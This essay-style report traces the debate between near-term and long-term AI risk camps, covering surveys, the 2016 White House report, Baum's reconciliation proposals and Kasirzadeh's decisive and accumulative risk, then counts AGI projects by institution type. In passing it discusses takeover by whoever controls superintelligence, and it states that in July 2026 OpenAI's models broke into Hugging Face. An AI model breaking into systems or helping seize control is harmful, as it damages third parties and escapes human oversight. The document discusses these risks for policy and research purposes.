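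Ng pointed out that programs translating between English and Chinese had already processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and that malevolent AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away. Later language models also needed far more text than a person does but became good translators anyway, so this inefficiency turned out to be a poor guide to how soon machines would perform well.

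The Mars comparison also assumes plenty of warning, since a Martian population would grow visibly over generations. Good's intelligence explosion, if it is possible, could leave very little time between the first clear sign of danger and the danger itself.

Ng also thought the worry was already doing harm. He wrote on Quora that fear of killer AI was causing policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", though he gave no example. He thought job losses were the real problem, and in 2017 he argued that hype about evil AI was helping to whitewash them, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017). Fortune (2016) reported that he told a conference that other people were welcome to set up committees to study evil AI, but that he had no wish to join one.

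In a 2016 *New York Times* article, Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, called the fear of superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today" (quoted by Baum, 2016, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). She was referring to the sexism and racism that developers were building into programs that decide how companies and courts treat people. One of her examples was that racial bias in software for assessing criminal defendants in the United States could lead to harsher sentences for Black defendants.

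Crawford's charge includes both a judgment about what matters and a factual claim that attention to superintelligence reduces attention to discrimination. She pointed out that the warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. This shows that long-term concerns were gaining support, but not that the support would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination. Researchers did not test the factual claim with experiments until years later.

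Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI and another former member of the AAAI panel, tried to settle the question with a survey. In March 2016 AAAI asked 193 of its fellows, all established researchers, when they thought "we will achieve Superintelligence" as Bostrom defined it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results from the 80 who replied. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent answered "never". Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

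That November, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had asked only about timing, not whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Bostrom had asked some of the most cited AI researchers about the danger, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was surprised that this counted as evidence that he wasn't worried. Dafoe and Russell argued that by the same reasoning, people should ignore any catastrophic effects of climate change that are more than 25 years away.

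They were right about the survey. Three-quarters of the respondents expected superintelligence eventually, but that is little evidence of whether they feared it. The results were still evidence against urgency. No respondent expected superintelligence within ten years, and that forecast held up, since March 2026 passed without a system that clearly met Bostrom's definition. In his response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that both sides wanted to base claims about risk on data.

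Dafoe and Russell also used an example that appears in the 2015 agenda. In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and less than 24 hours later Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An eminent expert can be far too pessimistic, as Rutherford was, or far too optimistic, as Herbert Simon was in his failed predictions, so neither example helps much in judging which mistake people were making in 2016.

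### Dates and values

If everyone in this dispute had agreed that superintelligence would arrive in 2075, much of Ng's and Etzioni's arguments would no longer have applied, because both relied on the danger being very distant or impossible to foresee. They could still have argued that research in 2016 was too early to be useful. That is a question about how research works, and people with the same values and forecasts can disagree about it.

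Crawford's argument depended little on forecasts. She was comparing people already harmed by biased software with people who might suffer later, and no forecast can settle how much each group should count. The climate comparison is also about values, since Dafoe and Russell used it to argue that a catastrophe matters even if it is decades away. The insurance argument depends on both a forecast that the risk is more than negligible and a willingness to spend money guarding against something that probably won't happen.

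### The White House workshops and report

In 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy helped to organize five public workshops on AI and invited written comments, receiving 161. Conn (2016), in *The White House Considers the Future of AI*, reported that many speakers at the first two workshops wanted the government to concentrate on short-term concerns. Etzioni opened by saying that there was ample time to deal with AGI later and that jobs and privacy should come first. When an audience member questioned him, he added that increasingly complex software would behave in more unexpected ways. A later workshop in Pittsburgh was specifically about safety and control.

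The written comments were just as divided. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the long-term risks of AI, collected extracts from them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016). One MIRI researcher asked for more scientists trained to search for ways a system could fail. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said that fears of rogue AI were based on the mistaken assumption that machines could become conscious. AAAI said that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence. But it also asked for a new discipline of AI safety engineering, and suggested that the government consider limits on automated decisions where machines act too fast for people to supervise them.

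In October 2016 the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates federal science policy, published its conclusions. Its technology committee judged that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy" and should not be the main driver of AI policy. It gave several reasons:

- General AI was at least decades away. The covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years.
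- An intelligence explosion was far from certain, and machine intelligence might keep improving gradually even after passing the human level.
- In the near to medium term, the right policies were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified.
- The best preparation for speculative risks was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term ones.

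The third reason would make the dispute irrelevant to policymakers for the time being. This was plausible in 2016, because hiring AI experts and funding research on reliable software made sense on either view. But once highly capable models are close, people holding the two views would favor different laws. For example, California's rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would make little sense if nobody had reason to fear such models.

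The council recommended that the government watch for signs that general AI was approaching, and that companies keep officials informed about their progress. It also warned that competition might make companies more secretive, which would make their progress harder to monitor. The possible signs that researchers had described to the government included a single method that could replace many specialized ones, and a robot that could do all the routine housecleaning as well as a person. Another was transfer of learning between tasks, so that a program trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to write poetry in Russian. General-purpose language models replaced many specialized methods and transferred learning between tasks within about seven years, while the housecleaning robot has taken longer. The council's 20-year forecast runs until 2036, but it already looks doubtful.

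President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired* published that month. He said most people were worried about whether a machine would take their job, not about the singularity (World Economic Forum, 2016). He thought it prudent to look for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching, perhaps in three or five decades, so that a later generation could work out what to do. MIRI called the White House report "very promising" because it acknowledged the risk and supported research. Etzioni thought it had helped to correct alarmist press coverage. Both sides could accept the government's position, partly because it postponed the choice between them.

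### Presentists and futurists

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who runs a small research organization on global catastrophes, proposed a more permanent settlement between the two factions. He called people who want attention on existing and near-term AI "presentists" and those who want it on radically transformative future AI "futurists", and acknowledged that some experts want both.

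Baum found that futurists had come to their position in different ways. Some, such as Goertzel and Legg, wanted to build a machine with general intelligence because it would be a great intellectual achievement, and accepted that their work might have no practical use for years. Others began with the ethical view that all lives matter equally, including future lives, and reasoned that there could be many more people in the future than are alive today. On this view, even a small chance of catastrophe is extremely important. A one in a thousand chance of saving eight billion people saves eight million lives on average, before counting anyone not yet born. People who distrust calculations with very small and uncertain probabilities will find this unconvincing, whatever they think about AI.

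Baum thought most presentists shared the usual outlook of scientists and engineers, who prefer working systems to speculation and whose profession rewards results that colleagues can test. Like the researchers Nilsson described, they worried about losing respectability, and they remembered how earlier hype had ended in funding cuts. Many thought the social effects of their work were someone else's job. Those who took an interest in these effects found that politicians and the public also preferred to talk about current problems.

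Baum found it ironic that opponents of racial bias in sentencing and some futurists appeal to the same principle, that everyone counts equally. These futurists include future people, and so conclude that biased sentencing is a minor issue compared with the survival of humanity.

Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of molecules, had a similar split. According to research by Cynthia Selin that Baum cites, most nanotechnology researchers wanted attention and funding to go to existing and near-term work rather than the transformative machines that a minority hoped to build eventually. This suggests that such a split can develop without any special feature of AI, in a field with practical results to protect and much more ambitious long-term goals to argue about.

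### Intellectualists and societalists

Baum proposed dividing people instead into "intellectualists", who think AI should be developed for its own sake, and "societalists", who think it should be developed for its effects on society. A researcher who wants to build a more accurate image recognizer or AGI simply because the problem is interesting is an intellectualist. Crawford and Bostrom are both societalists, and Baum wanted them to stop arguing with each other and work together on three measures.

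1. **Professional norms.** AI researchers should come to regard benefiting society as part of their job. Baum recommended starting with near-term issues, which are easier to interest them in. He hoped the norm would last until advanced AI arrived, and that some researchers who began thinking about ethics would come to care about future generations.
2. **Technical research useful for any AI.** One example is avoiding side effects. In his 2016 column, Baum compared a drone that should kill terrorists without killing civilians to a future superintelligence that should trade shares without attacking anyone. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google and elsewhere, described problems of this kind and won praise from both factions.
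3. **Policy.** Governments should hire AI experts, who could work on current systems now and on more advanced ones later. They should also create lasting institutions, and write some rules in general terms so that the rules remain relevant as the technology changes.

These measures reduce the disagreement. A presentist and a futurist can agree that the government should hire ten AI experts, but their disagreement returns when the experts' manager has to decide how many should examine sentencing software and how many should study loss of control. Baum wanted to remove the dispute from decisions where it was unnecessary, and he left the rest unresolved. He accepted that societalists would still disagree about which effects mattered most, and called this normal ethical and political debate.

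General wording for laws has the same limitation. Baum gives the example of a rule to "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Crawford and Bostrom could both support this rule, but a court applying it would have to decide whether a design that reduced discrimination today was more beneficial than one that slightly reduced the chance of a catastrophe in 2060.

Baum's alternative division is also weaker than it first appears. Ng believed that AI would improve society and that its developers should help displaced workers, so he was a societalist by Baum's definition. Ng could have adopted the proposed norm without changing his mind about long-term risk or doing any research on it.

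The bargain is also uneven, because presentists get immediate work on their own concerns, while futurists mostly get norms, experts and institutions that they hope will be useful later. That is a reasonable exchange if there are decades to build these up and redirect them. But if highly capable AI arrives within a few years, officials will have to prepare for it while still dealing with biased software, and will again have to decide how much time to give to each.

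## 2018 to 2021: researchers question the division

Baum wanted presentists and futurists to cooperate despite their different priorities. Other researchers soon argued that the two groups' concerns were less separate than either group supposed. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) wrote that treating these concerns as entirely disconnected was a mistake, and gave each group a reason to take the other's work seriously.

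Futurists should pay attention to current issues because today's research directions, policies and collaborations could significantly change what happens later. Baum's proposal to hire experts and create lasting institutions relies on the same reasoning. Presentists could use the futurists' forecasting and contingency planning. For example, a legislature writing rules for chatbots needs some idea of what chatbots will be able to do when the rules take effect, which may be years later.

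The argument addressed to futurists shows that some current work has long-term value, but it doesn't show which work does or how much value it has. A futurist could accept this argument, support those institutions, and still have no interest in most disputes about privacy.

### Four distinctions behind two labels

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the categories themselves. Carina Prunkl, a philosopher at Oxford, and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, found that people were using the two labels for four different distinctions:

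- Capabilities: whether an issue comes from current AI systems or from much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether people already understand the issue fairly well or have to speculate about it.
- Extremity: whether to consider effects of every size or concentrate on the very largest.

All four are matters of degree, and researchers often mixed them within a single definition. In a 2017 guide to careers in AI policy, Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. By these definitions, AI-generated propaganda is both if it is a problem now and more advanced AI will make it much worse. A problem that will first arise in 15 years, but doesn't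 depend on much more advanced AI, is neither.

Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the labels also led researchers to misjudge each other. One of their examples was the dispute over Etzioni's survey. They thought he and Bostrom disagreed less about dates than about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk at the time.

Prunkl and Whittlestone mainly proposed separating capabilities from impacts. They charted the capability of AI systems against the time horizon of the systems' effects. The usual labels, near-term and long-term, cover two opposite corners of the chart, current systems with immediate effects and advanced systems with distant ones. This leaves out current systems with long-lasting effects, such as software that makes an existing inequality very hard to reverse, or products that collect a lot of data and gradually change how much privacy people expect. Prunkl and Whittlestone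 placed most of their own research near this corner because others had neglected it. Whittlestone later helped write *A survey of the potential long-term impacts of AI*, which examines such effects in science, cooperation, power, values, and the ways people form beliefs.

The chart still leaves "long-term" vague. A change in attitudes to privacy might last 50 years, which is a long time to a legislator but not to a futurist thinking about the next million years, who would want to know what could make the change permanent. Prunkl and Whittlestone raised their examples as research questions and did not describe a mechanism that would make such changes permanent.

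They treated certainty and extremity mainly as reasons for choosing a topic. These reasons often conflict, because the most extreme possibilities tend to be the least certain. Ng appealed to certainty in his comparison with overpopulation on Mars, while the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research on advanced AI, said it preferred to work on developments that would affect more people more deeply.

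Prunkl and Whittlestone found that these preferences reflected disagreements about both values and facts, like those that had divided Crawford, Ng and Etzioni from the futurists. They therefore asked researchers to specify what they meant by "near-term" and "long-term", state the assumptions behind their priorities, and find out why other people's priorities differed.

### Sorting five issues

The table applies their four distinctions to five common concerns, as of December 2026. The entries are rough judgments.

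| Issue | Date of effects | Capability needed | Certainty | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | Now | Narrow AI | Well documented | Serious for the people it unfairly rejects |
| Job loss | Some now, mass loss at an unknown date | Current AI for some jobs, AGI for nearly all | Early signs visible, eventual scale unknown | From individual hardship to mass unemployment |
| AI-run cyberattacks | Small ones now, much larger ones possible later | Current frontier models, perhaps better ones for attacks on whole power grids | Documented on a small scale | From one company's data to a continent's electricity |
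| Concentration of power | Under way, with an unknown end point | Current AI for commercial dominance, superintelligence for total control | Dominance visible, takeover conjectural | From weak competition to permanent rule by a few |
| Human extinction | Unknown | Probably far beyond current AI | Conjectural | The most extreme possible |

The labels "near-term" and "long-term" suit biased hiring software and human extinction fairly well, but "near-term" poorly describes how long bias will last. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas point out in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024, first released in 2023) that bias and discrimination will persist for the foreseeable future. They add that "near-term" can make people who care about these problems sound short-sighted, while "long-term" can flatter people who apply it to themselves.

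The labels do not fit the other three issues well. Ng considered job loss a real and present problem, whereas Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh listed wide-scale job loss among longer-term concerns. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, finds early disruption in many industries but great uncertainty about how far it will go. An official who treats job loss as near-term might plan retraining for a few occupations and be unprepared if most shrink, while one who treats it as long-term might do nothing for people already out of work.

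In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the kind of AI-run cyberattack that once seemed to require future systems. The term "concentration of power" covers very different events. *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an essay from Cambridge's Trust & Technology Initiative, warns that bias, unemployment and the growing power of technology companies could together lock in extreme global inequality. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence. Competition law might help with a dominant company, but probably not with a group that already controls a superintelligence.

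Some of the confusion arises because the names of the issues are too broad. "Job loss", for example, covers both "a chatbot replaces the staff of one call center" and "AI replaces workers in most occupations". Each of these events has a clearer date, required capability and severity than "job loss" does. Splitting an issue into specific events therefore reduces the confusion, whatever labels people use afterwards.

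### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) focuses more on how the two groups could influence governments. Charlotte Stix coordinated the European Commission's expert group on AI while they were writing it, and Matthijs Maas worked at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk. They borrowed an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, countries with very different religions and political systems adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 without settling where human rights come from.

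Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement looks impossible to resolve in the time available and both sides share a practical problem that can't wait. Stix and Maas thought AI policy met both conditions. The field was young, and its institutions and ways of describing problems would soon become harder to change. Policymakers who saw experts quarreling in public might also start treating them as competing interest groups.

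Disinformation is one of their suggested subjects. A presentist and a futurist could both support a law requiring labels on AI-generated videos without changing their views. The presentist might support it because fake videos are already deceiving voters, and the futurist because a society that cannot establish basic facts would respond badly to an emergency involving advanced AI.

Stix and Maas also suggested limits on military AI, norms for publishing research that others could misuse, and rules against opaque systems that shape what people see and believe. Presentists worry about companies and governments using such systems for manipulation and surveillance. Futurists worry about "value lock-in", in which one generation uses technology to impose its values indefinitely.

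They used three historical cases to argue that experts have more influence when they cooperate:

- In 2003 Eric Drexler and the chemist Richard Smalley argued publicly about whether tiny machines could build things atom by atom. Popular coverage reduced nanotechnology to a fight between irreconcilable sides, and Stix and Maas think the field missed a chance to interest politicians in developing it responsibly.
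- At Asilomar in 1975, biologists agreed on shared standards for research that combined DNA from different organisms. Their open discussion gave policymakers a better understanding of the risks.
- In the 1950s and 1960s, a group of natural and social scientists opposed defenses against ballistic missiles. They maintained a high level of agreement on specific policies and built relationships with American officials and Soviet scientists, which helped to bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such defenses.

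These cases are some evidence that unity helps, though three selected examples cannot show how often it does. They are weaker evidence that agreeing on a policy helps when people do not share reasons for it. The missile scientists agreed on the reasons as well as the policy, because they had developed a common theory of nuclear deterrence and persuaded officials to accept it. The biologists were discussing the dangers of one technique and did not have to cooperate with a rival faction more concerned about a different danger.

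Stix and Maas described three ways an agreement of this kind can fail. One is that it may be brittle, because people who have not examined their disagreement do not know when it will reappear. Suppose both groups agree that developers should consider misuse before publishing research, and a company then wants to release a powerful model for anyone to download. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that researchers in AI ethics approach the governance of such models mainly through liability and accountability, while those in AI safety concentrate on misuse. The ethics researchers might accept the release if somebody is responsible for any harm, but the safety researchers might want to prevent the release.

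An agreement can also end a useful argument too soon. Both groups might settle quickly on policy X when a longer discussion would have persuaded them to prefer policy Y.

The third danger is vagueness. People can all sign a statement that developers "should ensure responsible AI development" while meaning different things by it, whereas a certification scheme with specified safety tests commits them to something specific. Baum's rule about choosing the more beneficial design is vague in the same way. Stix and Maas considered a vague agreement the worst outcome, because it discourages open disagreement without producing any action.

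They acknowledged that their proposal assumes AI policy is urgent and the deeper debate is intractable, and that some people would dispute both assumptions. How urgent a policy is often depends on how soon powerful AI will arrive, which is one of the questions the agreement is supposed to let people set aside.

### The medium term

*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) proposed the "medium-term AI hypothesis", which holds that there is an intermediate period in which AI is important from both presentist and futurist perspectives. Autonomous weapons are one example. Baum wrote that existing AI could not adequately distinguish enemy soldiers from civilians but that medium-term AI might, which matters to people already worried about these weapons. Futurists have reason to care because military competition could encourage a race to build AGI.

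Baum defined near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or that developers have a clear path to building. He defined long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. Because the two definitions use different criteria, near-term AI can remain in use for a very long time. The US Air Force plans to fly its B-52H bombers, built in the 1960s, through the 2050s. If it installed a current targeting program and never replaced it, that program would be near-term AI still in use well beyond the 25 years that Etzioni treated as the foreseeable future.

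The hypothesis could be wrong. Presentists lose interest as predictions become less certain, and futurists gain interest as AGI gets closer. If AGI were 500 years away, there could be a "dead zone" of centuries too uncertain to interest presentists and too unimportant to interest futurists. If AGI is fairly close, their interests are more likely to overlap, but the medium term is also shorter, which leaves less time to act.

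Baum found the best support in governance institutions, because they last. The UN Security Council has had permanent seats for the same five countries since 1945, although world politics has changed enormously. An AI institution created to handle privacy and employment issues could still exist when governments have to deal with AGI.

The evidence on companies was less clear. Baum asked whether research toward AGI would be profitable along the way, which would give companies a financial reason to continue even when doing so was against the public interest. He left the question open in 2020. Companies now sell general-purpose models while trying to build AGI, so the incentive he described exists, and it concerns both groups.

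The Trust & Technology Initiative suggested a more definite period, 5 to 15 years ahead. Its argument uses the "Collingridge dilemma", in which people cannot easily predict a technology's effects before it has developed, but often cannot change those effects by the time they are obvious. Researchers who study the next 5 to 15 years might find problems that are predictable enough to prepare for and not yet entrenched. This approach depends on AI improving at a reasonably steady rate. If AI improves much faster than expected, a problem forecast for 15 years ahead may arrive before anyone has prepared.

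### Decisive and accumulative risk

A later argument complicates the classification of extinction, which looked like the clearest long-term issue in the table. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a decline from which humanity could never recover. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause such an outcome. In the "decisive" version, a very powerful system causes an abrupt catastrophe, as in the story of the machine that turns everything into paperclips. In the "accumulative" version, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some further event causes an irreversible collapse.

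Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative version with a scenario set in 2040, after AI has caused years of manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and rights violations. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People no longer trust official information, so governments struggle to restore order or cooperate with each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

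The important assumption is that the failures affect one another. Suppose a society depends on five systems, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail that year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose the power supply has the same 10 percent chance of failing, but each failure gives the next system a 50 percent chance of failing too. The chance that all five fail in sequence is then 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 160. Assessing the systems separately, at 10 percent risk each, would not reveal this difference.

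Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected. COVID-19, for example, quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Interconnection helps explain how a collapse could become global, but not why it would be permanent. Countries recovered from the pandemic's economic disruption. The 2040 scenario also goes beyond ordinary AI, since in it automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier pathogens.

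If both kinds of risk are real, they need different institutions. Kasirzadeh proposes central controls on the most advanced AI, similar to those on nuclear weapons, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. For accumulative risk, many specialized bodies would monitor their own sectors and share information, as financial regulators do to find threats to the whole banking system. These bodies would need to recognize when society was approaching a dangerous threshold, and nobody yet knows how to measure that. Kasirzadeh recommends simulations as a next step.

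This gives futurists a reason to care about some present harms, but Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not every social risk has existential implications. Biased hiring software could ruin someone's career without making the collapse of civilization more likely, and most presentists would consider that harm reason enough to regulate the software.

### Disagreements that new labels leave in place

More precise terms than "near-term" and "long-term" would help officials explain their positions, but would not necessarily make them agree. Suppose two officials stop using those terms and agree on every entry in the table, but one thinks AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction this century and the other thinks the chance is 1 in 10. They will probably want to spend very different amounts on prevention. Two other officials might both say 1 in 100 but disagree about whether people who do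 not yet exist should count as much as people who are suffering now.

In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) expect disagreements over exact probabilities and impacts to continue. They recommend evaluating each risk separately from the politics surrounding it. An official can then ask how likely a catastrophe is without first deciding whether the people warning about it are trying to gain influence.

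More evidence might narrow the range of estimates, but people also interpret evidence differently. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether AGI would transform society are largely philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history, and only partly disagreements about the technology itself. After watching the same demonstration of a new model, one person could expect a sudden break with the past and another could expect companies to take decades to adopt it.

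Bristow and colleagues call the division into two opposing camps a "false binary". People also disagree about open-source models, corporate power, and whether anyone can measure intelligence, and a person's opinion on one of these does not determine their opinion on the others. Both the political left and the political right are divided on whether to take uncontrollable AI seriously. Other groups, such as security professionals and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, fit neither camp.

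But Bristow and colleagues also find that one of the main differences between the ethics and safety communities is how likely they think uncontrollable AI is. They find that the communities' values differ too. Safety researchers tend to seek the greatest benefit for the most people, including future generations, while ethics researchers tend to give priority to people who are already disadvantaged. These two disagreements would affect how a government divided its budget, even though there may be many more than two positions on AI.

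The safety and ethics communities have also remained fairly separate. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80 percent of research collaborations stayed within one field, and that a small number of authors made most of the connections between the two. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), participants thought the communities had compatible goals but different methods. One described recent opportunities to bring them together as superficial.

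Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers on AI ethics and safety, published up to July 2025, and used a language model to score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' ideas. They classed 95.4 percent as disengaged. This figure probably overstates the hostility between the fields. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but their scoring also applies the label to papers that had no reason to discuss them, such as a technical study of errors in image recognition.

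Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side with little discussion of their differences, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 rejected the other field's position. Moral reasoning, including the question of whose values an AI system should follow, came up in about 31 percent of both the connecting papers (18) and the rejecting papers (10), compared with 10 percent of those that placed the concerns side by side. These counts are small, but they suggest that the fields engage each other most directly on a question about values. Some researchers use safety methods to give AI systems better moral principles, while others doubt that anyone can combine people's conflicting values into a single goal for a machine.

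## Since 2017: companies overtake universities in building general AI

While university researchers debated how to classify AI's risks, companies took the lead in building general AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87 of them, and universities working on their own made one. But universities still publish most AI research. Older counts of projects trying to build AGI also show a much narrower gap between companies and universities.

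### Counting AGI projects

The AGI community that formed in the 2000s was small enough for one researcher to try to list every project. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45 projects, most of them at universities or companies. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72. Both surveys came from Baum's organization, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

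For both surveys, the researchers searched Google, the field's journal and conference proceedings, and earlier reviews. In 2020 they added the company database Crunchbase, the code-sharing site GitHub, and suggestions from readers of the first survey. A project counted if it was trying to build AGI, human-level AI or superintelligence and had shown some sign of activity in the previous three years, even just a blog post.

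The researchers then read what each project had published and sorted the projects by type of institution, country, size, goals and several other attributes, which social scientists call "coding". Pei Wang's project at Temple University counted as academic, for example, while OpenAI counted as both a private company and a nonprofit.

A longer list could mean more projects or just a better search. To distinguish between the two, Fitzgerald and colleagues also used the wider search to look for projects that had been active in 2017, and coded all three lists by the same rules.

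| Type of institution | 2017, original search (45 projects) | 2017, wider search (70 projects) | 2020, wider search (72 projects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 20 | 21 | 15 |
| Private company | 11 | 32 | 39 |
| Company with publicly traded shares | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Nonprofit | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Government | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| No institution | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The columns add up to more than the number of projects because a few projects had two types of institution.

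The original 2017 list has 11 private companies and the 2020 list has 39, an increase of 28. Of that increase, 21 comes from the wider search, which found companies that were already active in 2017 but that Baum had missed. The other seven reflect a change between 2017 and 2020.

The wider search added just one academic project, probably because academics publish in the journals and proceedings that Baum had already searched, while a start-up may have only a website and a company profile. With the added projects counted, private companies already outnumbered academic projects by 11 in 2017. By 2020, the number of academic projects had fallen from 21 to 15, and companies led by 24.

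Even the increase of seven companies is uncertain, because a search made in 2020 can easily miss a start-up that closed in 2018. By 2020, 12 of Baum's original 45 projects had become inactive, but only one of the 25 that the wider search added to the 2017 list had. If the added projects had closed at the same rate, the search should have found about nine closed projects, so it may have missed about eight.

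Some start-ups also work privately before they announce themselves, which causes an error in the opposite direction. Fitzgerald and colleagues found six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public presence until later, and suggested that about six more might be hidden in 2020. Each of these errors is about as large as the increase.

The decline in academic projects is better established, because Fitzgerald and colleagues could trace what happened to individual projects. Projects ended mainly because their leaders moved on, though not always to companies. Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee went to industry, but Pat Langley moved to another university and Stuart Shapiro retired.

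These counts matter for policy because the two kinds of project had different aims. Baum found in 2017 that academic projects mostly aimed to advance knowledge, while corporate projects more often stated an aim of benefiting humanity and were more likely to work on safety. By 2020 there was also a large group of small companies that did no safety work. One earlier proposal was for universities to set up review boards for dangerous AGI research, like those that review experiments on people. Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that such boards would still be useful, but that the growing number of corporate projects made company governance more important.

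### Deep learning and project size

The surveys left out groups that worked only on deep learning, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. Deep learning, the method behind today's frontier models, trains networks with many layers of simple calculating units to find patterns in data. Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded these groups because there was far too much deep learning research to examine project by project, and including it would have crowded out everything else.

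But general-purpose models came out of that research. Google Brain researchers helped to invent the transformer, the network design that large language models use, and introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages. Google Brain is not among the 72 projects, while OpenAI and DeepMind are, because they openly wanted to build AGI. The surveys are therefore a better guide to who was trying to build AGI than to who was doing the research that made general systems possible.

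The counts also treat every project as equal, so a founder working alone and all of DeepMind each count as one corporate project. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed projects with five or fewer full-time staff as small and those with 50 or more as large, and the largest project had over 100 times as many people as the smallest.

Two of the four largest AGI projects in 2020 were at companies, DeepMind and OpenAI. The other two, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, were academic projects based in Lausanne, Switzerland. Both academic projects were trying to simulate brains on computers, and the European Commission supported the Human Brain Project partly because it hoped to revive Europe's economy. Universities could still assemble very large teams when a government paid for them, but these teams were not training general-purpose models.

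### Notable models and published papers

The AI Index uses a different measure, based on notable models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, selects these models by hand, looking for advances in the state of the art, historical importance or many citations. By this measure, academic laboratories working alone developed about 65 percent of large machine learning models in the early 2010s and under 10 percent by the early 2020s, according to the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026).

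Universities contributed more in 2025 than the count of one academic model suggests. They made five other models jointly with companies, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had a part in four of the year's notable models. The count can also favor companies that release many models, such as OpenAI, which accounted for 19. Still, any reasonable adjustment seems unlikely to put universities ahead.

Universities, however, publish far more AI papers than companies do. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI publications published in 2024. Among those with a known type of institution, universities produced 68.1 percent, governments 12.4 percent and companies 11.5 percent.

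Both results can be true because a frontier model takes far more work than a paper. A professor with four students can write several papers a year using a few computers. A frontier model takes a large staff and enormous computing power, and its developer may publish little about it. Suppose 200 university groups of five people each write four papers a year, while a company with 1,000 researchers releases one model and publishes nothing. The universities, with the same number of researchers as the company, would produce all 800 papers but no model.

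Neither measure isolates AGI research. The count of papers covers all of AI, including narrow work such as spotting tumors in scans. It also gives a minor paper as much weight as the one that introduced the transformer, and it leaves out research that companies keep secret. The count of notable models can include narrow ones, and it leaves out theory, testing methods and other research that does not produce a new model.

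Lists of the most cited papers are becoming less informative about frontier AI research. Companies working without universities produced 19 of the 100 most cited AI publications of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, although the 2024 list may still change as citations accumulate. Their research probably did not get worse, since they were building nearly all the notable models during this period. More likely, they published less of it. Companies have also become more secretive about their models. Companies and other developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

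### The cost of training

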